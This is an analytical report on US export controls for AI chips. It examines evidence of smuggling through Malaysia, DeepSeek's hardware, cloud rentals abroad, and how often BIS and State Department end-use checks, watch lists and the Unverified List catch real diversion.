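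Malaysia itself has become more suspicious. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. In October 2026 it intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers that were falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). That one shipment was worth almost as much as all 50 that C4ADS found. By late 2026 there was good evidence that some chips leaked through Malaysia, but little of it came from the import figures.

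### What chips did DeepSeek have?

According to DeepSeek's own technical report of December 2024, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek then built R1, the model that caused the stir in January 2025, on top of V3.

On 23 January Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about because of the export controls. He offered no evidence. A week later the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it was counting Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H20, and thought only about 10,000 were H100s. Chinese companies could buy H800s without a license until November 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so most of DeepSeek's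 chips could have been bought legally.

Whether DeepSeek had restricted chips, whether anyone broke the law to get them and whether the chips were used to train a particular model are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't settle the others.

DeepSeek said it had H800s. The public evidence that it had H100s comes mostly from US officials. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The officials may well have had good intelligence, but they didn't publish it.

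Even if DeepSeek used H100s, that wouldn't prove a violation, because "access" could mean renting them in another country. Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would be much harder to explain without a violation, since the January 2026 relaxation did not cover them, but a reseller rather than DeepSeek might have committed it. US authorities do not appear to have charged DeepSeek over its chips.

Nvidia has defended DeepSeek from the start, and Heijmans (2025) reported that the company did not think DeepSeek had violated export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers the opposite, according to Quartz: "It's happening. It's a fact." Kessler has the stronger case on diversion in general, and Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest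 in fewer controls, but the company could still be right about DeepSeek.

If DeepSeek's report is accurate, 2,048 H800s were enough for V3's final training run, so a secret stock of H100s isn't needed to explain the model. The report doesn't rule out a larger stock, though, because its chip-hours leave out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek could also have used thousands of H100s to answer users' questions rather than to train V3.

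In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This evidence comes from the model, not the shipment, so it bears more directly on how a company made the model. But a Blackwell chip rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same fingerprint as one smuggled into Inner Mongolia.

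### Renting chips without moving them

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) relayed the story from the Wall Street Journal and added that Malaysia's government was checking it. The engineers' company, which the Journal did not name, rented the servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, the company's Singapore subsidiary had signed an earlier rental agreement. As Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register a business in Malaysia.

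The arrangement seems to have been lawful because the Malaysian company rented the servers instead of buying them. It would still be an excellent lead for someone looking for shell companies, since the company was new, had a Chinese parent, used restricted chips and took care to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Chinese customers' use of cloud computing outside China as generally permitted under the US rules of the time. Under Malaysian law, local operators were in principle free to rent computing capacity to almost any client, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). However, no court has tested the case, and BIS's May 2025 policy statement leaves some doubt about whether the arrangement was lawful.

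The chips could thus have been at the location listed in their export papers, and an end-use check that counted the servers would have found nothing missing, even though a Chinese company still got its models.

*Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a paper from the Singapore research institute ISEAS, finds that Chinese workloads in Malaysia may rival or exceed American ones once data centers where tenants install their own hardware in someone else's building are included. This complicates the innocent explanation for Malaysia's server imports, which is that the servers went to its new data centers. Even if most did, Chinese companies may be using a large share of them.

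The November 2026 rule would change the answer for a rental of this size. The Journal reported about 300 servers, which at eight H100s each is 2,400 chips, roughly three times the rule's threshold.

### From a diverted chip to a training run

A Chinese company can train a model without diverted chips, and a diverted chip may never be used for training. Training a large model takes many chips in one place, connected by fast networking and working on the same job for weeks. The 50 shipments that C4ADS documented were worth $268,000 on average, or about one eight-chip server each. Even a single buyer who collected all of them would have only about 45 servers with 360 chips, roughly a sixth of the cluster that DeepSeek reported for V3. Repeating V3's final run on them would take close to eleven months if the chips were as fast as H800s.

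Smuggling as a whole is probably much larger. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. That would be enough for many big training runs. But the median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power. So if all we know about a model is that a company trained it in China, the company probably used lawful or Chinese-made chips, unless the leading AI companies get far more than their share of the smuggled ones, which is possible.

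Many chips instead run finished models for users or support research at universities such as Tsinghua, which has obtained restricted chips, according to *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* by the business-intelligence company WireScreen. WireScreen also identified several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets its chips from Malaysia. These claims don't prove that any chips were delivered, but a server shipped from Malaysia to Hong Kong could be going to a buyer in Russia.

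## What inspectors found when they visited the buyers

Unlike trade figures, an end-use check can settle whether particular servers are in the building listed in the paperwork. In the checks with published results, inspectors usually found nothing wrong. How often they found problems depends heavily on which buyers they visited and what their agency counts as a bad result.

### One check from start to finish

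Suppose an American exporter has sent 50 AI servers to a data center in Malaysia. A BIS specialist picks the shipment from export records, and a supervisor approves the check. According to a May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the specialist then asks the exporter for documents, including the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the invoice or air waybill and, if possible, photographs of the product. Specialists don't have to obtain these, but an inspector who arrives without them has little to compare the servers with.

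Next, the specialist notifies the host government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges a date with help from the US embassy, so the buyer normally knows that someone is coming. BIS aims to carry out a pre-license check within 14 days of the request and a post-shipment verification within 60, according to a 2025 GAO review of firearms exports. But the case system doesn't record the dates of the request or the visit, so BIS can't easily tell how often it meets those targets.

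The inspector is usually an export control officer, who lives abroad and covers a group of countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,600. GAO counted 11 officer positions in October 2024, when that fiscal year began. If the number stayed the same, each officer made almost 150 checks on average, or about three a week, besides meeting foreign officials and teaching companies about the rules. Where there is no officer, BIS sends special agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, or asks a diplomat to go as a favor.

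At the data center, the inspector's main job is to look at the goods, or at records of what happened to them if they are no longer there. Under the guidelines that GAO described in 2004, inspectors were also supposed to check whether the whole shipment was there and whether the buyer was using it as the license stated, and to watch for evasive answers. In the late 1990s, Commerce had a more detailed list for powerful computers, which GAO reproduced. Inspectors had to note the serial number, ask about upgrades, find out who had remote access, and judge whether the security looked too strict for a commercial site. For the 50 servers, this would mean walking along the racks and checking serial numbers against the invoice.

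Special agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but GAO explained that they can't conduct investigations during an end-use check abroad. If a manager refuses to unlock a door, the inspector can do little more than record the refusal.

The inspector sends a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the result in the case system within 10 days if it is favorable and within 5 days if it isn't. The supervisor makes the final decision, relying on the trip report. The auditors found that specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping documents when they submitted a check.

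A favorable rating means that the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations, which is hard to establish in one visit. An unfavorable rating means there was a violation, which could be diversion or an unauthorized use at the correct location. Inspectors leave a check unverified if the buyer won't cooperate, if they can't get in or find the business, or if they can't determine what happened to the goods. If only 30 of 50 servers are in the racks and nobody can explain where the others went, the check could be rated unfavorable or unverified, depending on how the inspector interprets the lack of an explanation.

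### The Russia and Belarus checks

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published the ratings for all 676 Russia and Belarus checks in its May audit. BIS was already refusing to license high-risk goods for those two countries, so its specialists focused on goods that might reach them through other countries. In that respect, the checks resemble the search for AI chips that reach China through Malaysia or Singapore.

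| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82.2%) | 2 (1.1%) | 29 (16.7%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (79.9%) | 36 (7.2%) | 65 (12.9%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

Assuming the completed ratings are correct, 5.6 percent of the checks involved a violation if none of the unverified cases did, and 19.5 percent if all of them did. Leaving out the unverified cases gives 6.5 percent, which is a fair estimate only if violations were about as common among them as among the completed checks.

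If being picked for a check counts as a flag, between 80.5 and 94.4 percent of these flags were false leads. That rate may be high partly because BIS doesn't pick only shipments that look suspicious. It also prioritizes sensitive types of goods and worrying destinations, so some of these buyers may have done nothing odd.

The number of unfavorable ratings rose from 2 to 36 in a year, while the number of checks less than tripled. Timing may be one reason. The strict Russia controls began in February 2022, almost five months into the fiscal year, and specialists often choose shipments that are at least a year old. Many of the goods that inspectors looked for in fiscal 2022 had probably left before the controls began, so sending them on to Russia may have been legal. Smugglers also needed time to set up new routes, and BIS may have become better at choosing targets. The ratings don't show which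 of these mattered most.

The share of checks that ended as unfavorable or unverified rose only slightly, from 17.8 to 20.1 percent, so this combined figure does not show the jump in unfavorable results.

The audit itself mixes up the two ratings in one place. The "almost 20 percent" in BIS's reply covered both, but the auditors summarized it as nearly 20 percent with "unfavorable outcomes". Someone who read only the summary could think that inspectors had found signs of a violation three and a half times as often as they did.

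None of these numbers is a rate for AI chips. Russia's buyers wanted many kinds of electronics and machinery, including small parts that a factory may use up before an inspector arrives. An AI server is heavy, has a serial number and normally stays in a rack for years, so an honest buyer should find it easier to show an inspector, which would tend to reduce the number of unverified cases. But one server can cost as much as a house, so a dishonest buyer has more reason to work at deceiving inspectors, which would make favorable ratings less reliable. It isn't clear whether the figures for AI chips would be higher or lower.

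### The results that BIS doesn't publish

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 2,988 checks of all kinds in fiscal 2022 and 2023, so the 676 with published ratings are less than a quarter of them. In fiscal 2025 it carried out 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but its annual report to Congress doesn't break them down by rating or type of goods. Applying the Russia shares to the total would give about 100 unfavorable checks, but there is no good reason to think that checks on buyers of machine tools in Germany or chips in Singapore would produce the same shares.

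The program was smaller four years earlier. BIS completed 1,030 checks in 49 countries in fiscal 2021, including 120 pre-license checks, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Almost three-quarters were in China, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Hong Kong, Turkey, India and Singapore. The share of checks done before export fell from about 12 percent to 3 percent by fiscal 2025. This shift affects comparisons of ratings over time, because a pre-license check tests whether a buyer seems genuine, while a post-shipment check tests whether the goods are there.

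BIS does not appear to have published the number of checks it has done for AI chips or data centers, or the ratings they received. Its officials have described AI chip smuggling as a priority, so it presumably has such a count or could produce one, though the case system would make this laborious. Outsiders would learn more about false leads from four numbers (checks completed and how many ended with each rating) than from most of the trade statistics.

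The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General gives yearly counts of post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong, but not a full set of ratings. BIS selected 84 shipments in fiscal 2020, 84 in 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024, for a total of 642. Even in 2023, the busiest year, it selected only about one export in 8,000.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the case system, and inspectors had never carried out 23 of those. The shipments in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, about as much as six eight-chip AI servers, so they can't have included much AI hardware. The other 76 had mostly got as far as a visit, but specialists hadn't submitted the results for a final rating. Half had been open for more than a year.

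At least 13 of those 76 had unsatisfactory results, which a count of closed cases would have left out. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. If difficult cases take longer to close than easy ones, counting only closed checks will make buyers look more honest than they are.

More visits to China wouldn't necessarily find more smuggled chips. BIS visits the buyer named in the paperwork, and smugglers send chips through a third country so that the paperwork names somebody other than the Chinese buyer. For chips smuggled through Malaysia, it would be more useful to visit the Malaysian data center where they are supposed to be.

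### Why arms buyers fail more often

The State Department runs a similar program, called Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defense goods. Officials can check a buyer before the license is issued, between licensing and shipment, or after shipment. In fiscal 2022 they rated 67 of 226 cases, or 30 percent, unfavorable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. In fiscal 2024 they closed 341 cases and rated 123 of them, or 36 percent, unfavorable, and in fiscal 2025 the share was 27 percent of more than 350 cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

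Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate for arms buyers is more fairly compared with BIS's combined 19.5 percent for unfavorable and unverified checks, because Blue Lantern's unfavorable cases include many that BIS would call unverified. Refusal to cooperate was the most common cause of unfavorable Blue Lantern results in both 2024 and 2025. In fiscal 2019, when the unfavorable share was over 40 percent, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described it as covering both cases with inconsistencies and cases where officials couldn't verify the information. Blue Lantern's rate is about five or six times the 5.6 percent unfavorable rate in the Russia and Belarus checks, but the gap is much smaller when the combined BIS figure is used.

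The causes of the 2024 results also show that an "unfavorable" result may have little to do with diversion. Officials attributed 32 cases to refusal to cooperate, 27 to damaging information about a foreign party or doubts about its reliability, 22 to a party missing from the license and 11 to insecure storage. They listed only four cases, about 1 percent of those closed that year, under unauthorized reexport or transfer, the category closest to diversion. Some of the 32 uncooperative buyers may have been hiding a diversion, but others may have objected to a foreign government inspecting their premises or failed to answer an email.

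In 2025 refusals rose to 55, even though the overall unfavorable share fell. Officials couldn't confirm the order or receipt of goods in 20 cases, or the existence of the foreign party in 9. These three causes account for 84 of the 118 listed for the year, and most of them would probably count as unverified under BIS's definitions. A case can have more than one cause, since only about 95 cases (27 percent of 350) were unfavorable.

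State screens license applications against a watch list of about 295,000 names and uses the matches to find candidates for a check, which should produce more bad results than picking applications at random. If officials turn down a buyer before issuing the license, nothing has shipped, so the finding can't show that the order was diverted. It may still be a success for the program, because preventing a bad sale is better than looking for the goods later.

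Regional rates are even harder to interpret because they are based on so few checks. In South and Central Asia, the share of unfavorable checks rose from 16.7 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. But the State Department began only about six checks there in 2024, so 16.7 percent would be a single unfavorable check. A few uncooperative companies could account for the whole increase.

Firearms allow a rough comparison of the two departments' checks, because control over most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns moved from State to Commerce in March 2020. GAO found that 73 percent of State's 376 firearms checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019 were favorable, compared with 92 percent of Commerce's 310 checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023. Foreign gun buyers are unlikely to have become that much more honest in four years, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the checks themselves.

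The gap doesn't come from differences in the ratings, because Commerce's other 8 percent includes both unfavorable and unverified checks. But most of State's checks involved a visit before the license, while most of Commerce's took place after shipment. State also did more of its checks in Africa, where 40 percent were unfavorable, compared with 13 percent in the Western Hemisphere. The goods overlapped only partly, because State's figures included fully automatic weapons.

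Commerce's high rate of favorable checks didn't mean there was little diversion either. In 2024 Commerce tightened its gun export rules after finding several cases of legally exported guns being diverted or misused. One of those guns, exported to Peru under a Commerce license, was used to kill a presidential candidate in Ecuador.

| Checks | Fiscal years | Number | Not favorable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
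| Commerce, Russia and Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 | 19.5% | Commerce Department Office of Inspector General |
| Commerce, countries of concern | 2000–2002 | 428 | 18% | GAO |
| Commerce, firearms | 2021–2023 | 310 | 8% | GAO |
| State, firearms | 2017–2019 | 376 | 27% | GAO |
| State, all defense goods | 2024 | 341 | 36% | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| State, all defense goods | 2025 | over 350 | 27% | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |

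The similarity between Commerce's results for 2000–2002 and those for Russia and Belarus twenty years later is probably a coincidence. The older checks covered licensed goods in eight countries, including China, India and Russia, and the ratings had different meanings then. In one older case, inspectors found no business at the buyer's address and rated the check unfavorable, whereas today a missing business is a standard reason for leaving a check unverified. A mismatched serial number could make an older check "inconclusive", but for an AI server it would be one of the strongest signs that the original had gone somewhere else.

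A fourth rating, "limited", covered checks in which inspectors couldn't account for the whole shipment. GAO's example was a computer that a company in India had moved to its office in another city. This rating would be useful for AI chips, because a cloud company may spread one order over several data centers and an inspector may have time to visit only one.

### The supercomputers of 1998

The closest precedent for checking AI chips is an American attempt to visit every powerful computer sold to certain countries. In 1997, several such computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without a license. Congress responded with a law that required the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed after it was shipped to any of 50 countries of concern, even if it had not needed a license.

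The law was a better way to measure diversion than anything BIS does now, because it covered all the machines and not just suspicious ones. The share of machines that inspectors found diverted would have been an estimate of the base rate of diversion, with no need to guess how officials chose their targets.

GAO found in 1999 that Commerce had completed checks on only 104, or 27 percent, of the 390 computers exported in the first year. In China it had completed checks on one of 191. Chinese policy didn't allow visits to the 105 machines that arrived before an agreement in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese certificate naming the end user. The agreement required the certificate, but American rules didn't yet oblige exporters to get one. Commerce thought asking to see either group would be futile.

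All 104 completed checks were favorable, but that tally left out the one known problem. Inspectors had discovered that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of the rules. Commerce was still investigating, so it counted the two computers among the 286 checks it had not completed. It disclosed the apparent violation elsewhere in its report to Congress.

Seven of the 390 computers didn't need a check after all, because the sale fell through or the machine went to a country that the law didn't cover. That leaves 383: 104 in order, two suspected diversions and 277 that inspectors hadn't verified. The share diverted could therefore have been anywhere from 0.5 to 73 percent. The top of that range is implausible, but the checks alone didn't rule it out. Commerce completed about half of its checks outside China, but even there, too many machines remained unchecked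 for the results to show much about how common diversion was.

Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. It couldn't name any other checks it had dropped because of them, according to GAO, but it was right about the trend. Visiting 390 machines a year would be a small job compared with checking AI servers. Malaysia alone imported the equivalent of about 9,000 eight-chip servers in April 2025. But buyers put thousands of AI servers in the same building, so a few hundred well-chosen visits could cover much of the trade if inspectors had time to count the servers at each site.

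GAO said in 2000, in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that end-use checks helped to detect physical diversion but, as inspectors traditionally carried them out, did not verify how buyers used the computers. Asking the manager about remote access was a start, but inspectors would have trouble confirming the answer by looking at a rack. The same problem arises when a Malaysian data center rents its chips to a Chinese company.

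### How far to trust the ratings

When the auditors asked, specialists couldn't find any documents, not even the inspector's trip report, for seven of the 111 Russia and Belarus checks that lacked supporting records in the case system.

The 111 files with missing records came from a sample of 157 that wasn't random, so such gaps may have been more or less common among all 676 checks. The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavorable and unverified cases but only 25 favorable ones, which they picked by judgment. Even if all 25 favorable files had gaps, at least 86 of the other 132 did too. So missing records were common in the cases where BIS might later want to take action against someone.

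A missing record makes a rating hard to check afterward, though the rating may still be right. The inspector may have seen every server and taken careful notes that somebody then left in an email folder. If a server turned up in Shenzhen two years after a favorable visit in Malaysia, investigators would want to know whether the inspector had seen its serial number. Without the shipping papers and photographs, they might have only the rating itself.

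The audit provides even less evidence about false clearances. The auditors examined only 25 of the 544 favorable checks, and for those they looked at whether documents supported the rating, not whether the goods were still there. If one in twenty favorable ratings were wrong, inspectors would have missed about 27 violations in addition to the 38 they reported. The range of 5.6 to 19.5 percent does not account for such missed violations.

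Older evidence raises some doubts about the visits as well as the files. When GAO surveyed the officials who had carried out checks from 2000 to 2002, three-quarters said they lacked technical training in important fields such as electronics and telecommunications. Of the companies GAO talked to in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, 36 percent said US officials hadn't asked about the license conditions or tried to verify them. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions. An inspector who doesn't ask about a condition won't discover that the buyer has broken it, so these failings would mostly have led to undeserved favorable ratings.

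Commerce said in 2004 that it was improving the process, and today's export control officers generally have a law enforcement background. But GAO found in 2025 that they got no special training when they started, and that their handbook and written procedures dated from 2016. Some officers didn't know the procedures existed or didn't find them useful.

Some checks are done by diplomats whose job is to help American companies sell more, which gives them a reason to hope that the buyer passes. Commerce's trade promotion officers carried out 14 of the firearms checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign companies from that country to attend an American gun show. Twice, the officer signed up the buyer for the show while completing the check. GAO didn't report that any of the resulting ratings was wrong, and checks by these officers are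 a small part of the total.

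## What happens to cases that are never settled

Inspectors left 94 of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks unverified, about one in seven. BIS then had to decide how to treat buyers that might have done nothing wrong. Its options range from a private note in its files to cutting a company off from most American technology. Most of them don't require proof of diversion.

### What BIS can do about a doubtful buyer

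In the Malaysian data center example, an inspector finds only 30 of 50 AI servers. The manager may be honest and the other 20 may be in a second building, but if nobody can find the transfer papers, BIS rates the check unverified.

The specialist should then put the company on an internal watch list. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS uses this list to pick out license applicants for extra screening. The company might never learn it was listed, and would notice only that a license took longer or didn't come. But the list does little about purchases that need no license, which until November 2026 included most sales of AI chips to Malaysian companies.

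The Unverified List is public, so it can do more damage. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023) sets out the consequences. Exporters cannot use license exceptions, which allow certain sales without a license, in deals involving a listed company. If a sale needs no license, the seller must get a signed statement from the company before shipping. The seller must also file export details for every physical item covered by the rules. The data center could still buy servers lawfully, but a supplier with many other customers might decide that the sale wasn't worth the extra work.

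The Entity List is much harsher than the Unverified List, because BIS usually refuses the licenses that a listed company's suppliers need. Adding a company to the Entity List also takes more evidence and a process involving several agencies. BIS uses the Unverified List partly for companies it knows too little about to justify putting them on the Entity List.

BIS can also open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether there is enough evidence to start a criminal or administrative case. Its guidelines require a lead after an unfavorable check, but not after every unverified one. A lead may not harm an innocent buyer if agents only read records, but the buyer's suppliers may get nervous if agents start questioning them.

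Two other measures are letters, usually sent to the seller. In a warning letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a company that it may have broken the rules but that BIS won't seek a penalty. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, almost four times its 65 convictions and 53 completed administrative actions combined. No court tests the accusations in these letters, so some of the 455 could be mistaken.

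In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a seller that it now needs a license for particular goods, destinations or customers. The April 2025 order to Nvidia about the H20 worked this way. BIS must see a risk before it sends a letter, but nobody needs to have broken a rule. The letters are normally private, so an innocent buyer may stop receiving deliveries and never learn why. BIS doesn't include the letters in its annual tally of enforcement actions, and outsiders can't count the buyers they affect.

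### When a government blocks the visit

An honest company can fail a check because its government won't let the inspector visit. This was a particular problem in China, where BIS faced long delays when it requested checks. On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the first broad chip controls, BIS set deadlines for these checks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) describes what happens when a host government's inaction prevents a check. If the check is still blocked 60 days after the request, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days of inaction, BIS starts the process of moving it to the Entity List, which is harsher. A company could therefore face the harsher listing even if it had offered to cooperate fully.

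Companies already on the Unverified List had less time because their second 60-day period began on the day of the announcement, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that BIS also amended its regulations so that a foreign government's "sustained and deliberate prevention" of a check could count toward adding a company to the Entity List.

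A good argument for the policy is that without it, a government could protect a smuggler just by ignoring BIS's requests for a visit, and BIS would have to keep allowing exports to a buyer it couldn't check. Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS, defended the policy as a way to prevent diversion. It also gave Chinese companies a reason to press their own government to allow visits, and BIS says it led directly to checks in China.

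But a listing under this policy is evidence about the government, and only very weak evidence about the buyer. It would be useful to separate these companies from those that couldn't produce their goods for inspection, but Torres Trade Law pointed out that BIS did not say which of the parties it added in October 2022 were listed because a government had failed to cooperate.

YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, joined the Unverified List that October. By 15 December the Biden administration had blacklisted it, according to headlines collected in *Recon* (Eglovitch, 2022). Headlines from the same day reported that WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer, was coming off the Unverified List. A company may therefore disappear from that list either because BIS has cleared it or because it has been blacklisted.

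### The companies that came off the list

WuXi Biologics develops and makes drugs for other companies. Two of its subsidiaries, in Wuxi and Shanghai, were among 33 Chinese parties that BIS put on the Unverified List on 8 February 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS Added 33 Persons from China to the Unverified List*. The company had been importing a type of filter and controllers for bioreactors. It said the subsidiaries were listed because US officials had not been able to carry out checks, according to a statement in Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement*.

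The listing wiped HK$77 billion ($9.9 billion) off WuXi Biologics' market value before the checks took place, according to Reuters' *Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified'*. Chinese authorities did not allow an inspection in Wuxi until late June. BIS removed the Wuxi subsidiary on 7 October, as WuXi Biologics told the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the Shanghai subsidiary on 16 December, according to WuXi Biologics (2022). The two had spent 241 and 311 days on the list. The Chinese government caused much of the delay, but not all of it, since BIS took more than three months after the inspection to remove the Wuxi subsidiary.

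Between October 2022 and December 2023, BIS removed 66 Chinese parties from the list in four rounds. The largest round was in August 2023, when it removed 27 after verifying that they were legitimate. Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 19, 2023* (2023) records the last four removals. The August rule names the companies but doesn't say when BIS added them, so the table shows how long a party would have waited if BIS had added it in one of the two large rounds of 2022. Parties added earlier waited longer.

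| Removal date | Chinese parties removed | Time listed if added in February 2022 | Time listed if added in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | 9 | 8 months | – |
| 16 December 2022 | 26 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 22 August 2023 | 27 | 18 months | 10 months |
| 19 December 2023 | 4 | 22 months | 14 months |

These removals are probably the best public record of suspicions that BIS later dropped, but they need careful counting. In August 2023 BIS took 35 parties off the list. It had verified 33 of them, including six outside China. The other two were Russian companies that it had put on the Entity List 14 months earlier. The 33 include Smart Cakrawala Aviation in Singapore and PT Smart Cakrawala Aviation in Indonesia, which look like two branches of one business.

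Few of the 27 Chinese parties look like buyers of large AI clusters. They include a food-testing center in Dandong, several optics companies and two universities. The removals show that an innocent organization can spend a long time on the list, but they don't show how often leads about AI chips are false.

They don't give one for other goods either. A listed company has to ask for removal and show that it is legitimate. An honest firm that has closed, or has found a supplier outside the United States, may never do so. Most buyers with an unverified check are never listed. Of the 94 unverified Russia and Belarus checks, only 8 led to a listing.

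Removal from the Unverified List doesn't fully prove a company's innocence. BIS has to be satisfied that the company is legitimate and reliable, but it doesn't have to trace everything the company ever bought. A company could show an inspector the machine named in the paperwork after selling another one. If its government delays the visit for months, a dishonest company also has time to borrow equipment or prepare documents.

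Politics may also affect the timing of removals. China Daily (2023) noted that BIS announced the August removals a day before Beijing announced a visit by the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Officials may have hurried the removals to improve the mood before her visit. They could have done so without changing the result of any inspection, and BIS said it had completed successful checks on all 33 parties.

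### Buyers that BIS failed to follow up

BIS told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that a party should go on the internal watch list within days of an unverified check. Of the 94 unverified checks, specialists added the party promptly in 26 cases, took between two months and a year in 30, and took more than a year in 23. The longest delay was 706 days. In the remaining 15 cases, they never added the party.

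Specialists made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked whether the parties were on the list. Without the audit, more than a third of the 94 might still have been missing from it. BIS blamed the heavy workload from the new Russia sanctions.

The Unverified List, which is public, had similar gaps. Specialists said they should have nominated parties for it in 19 cases but hadn't. In one of these, a company had not answered BIS's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

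A seller that screens its customers against the public lists would have found no match for that company. The company would have looked the same as a buyer that had passed a check, or one that BIS had never considered visiting. Being absent from the lists is therefore weak evidence that a buyer is honest.

Even signs of a violation didn't always lead to an investigation. Of the 38 unfavorable checks, 7 had no investigative lead, although BIS's guidelines required one. BIS officials said this was because of a lack of oversight or because staff had taken other action instead.

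The June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found the same problem with the 99 China and Hong Kong checks that BIS had left open. Among 76 of those checks, most of which had reached the visit stage, specialists had failed to open leads for 5 and failed to add parties to the watch list for 13. BIS acted on those 13 parties after the auditors pointed them out.

Inspectors had never carried out the other 23 checks. When BIS learned of this, it marked the buyers in its case system for extra scrutiny before any future exports from the United States. This is defensible, since specialists had picked those shipments for a reason. But any innocent buyers now face more suspicion because their checks were never done.

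Slow investigations also leave many cases unresolved. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in the period covered by the May audit, and had closed only 7. The auditors said a case generally takes four to five years. If AI chip cases take as long, one opened just after the first controls in October 2022 would finish between late 2026 and late 2027. The small number of convictions so far would then be unsurprising even if most of the suspicions were correct.

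### Detentions and seizures

Officials can also detain a shipment while they work out whether the export is lawful, or seize it from its owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025.

BIS doesn't say what happened to the detained goods, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that 473 shipments were innocent. An exporter might have cancelled the sale, corrected a false declaration or applied for the license it should already have had. Officials might also have released a shipment because they couldn't prove their suspicions in time.

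The detention and seizure totals may not cover the same shipments. If officers stopped a pallet of servers in September 2025 and seized it in November, the detention would count in fiscal 2025 and the seizure in fiscal 2026. Some of the 232 seizures could also involve goods that officers detained the year before or seized without a separate detention. So the share of detentions that ended in seizure could be well above or below the 33 percent calculated from the totals.

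Both figures cover goods of every kind. BIS's convictions that year included cases involving guns and drones sent to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela. AI chips may account for a tiny part of the detentions, especially since many chips never pass through an American port.

For an innocent buyer, the main harm from a detention is delay. Fifty AI servers at $300,000 each would tie up $15 million, and the data center might be paying for power and space it couldn't use.

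### The Nvidia inquiries that stalled

Some investigations may end because a senior official doesn't want them to continue. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleged this about the Commerce Department. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the CBS passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

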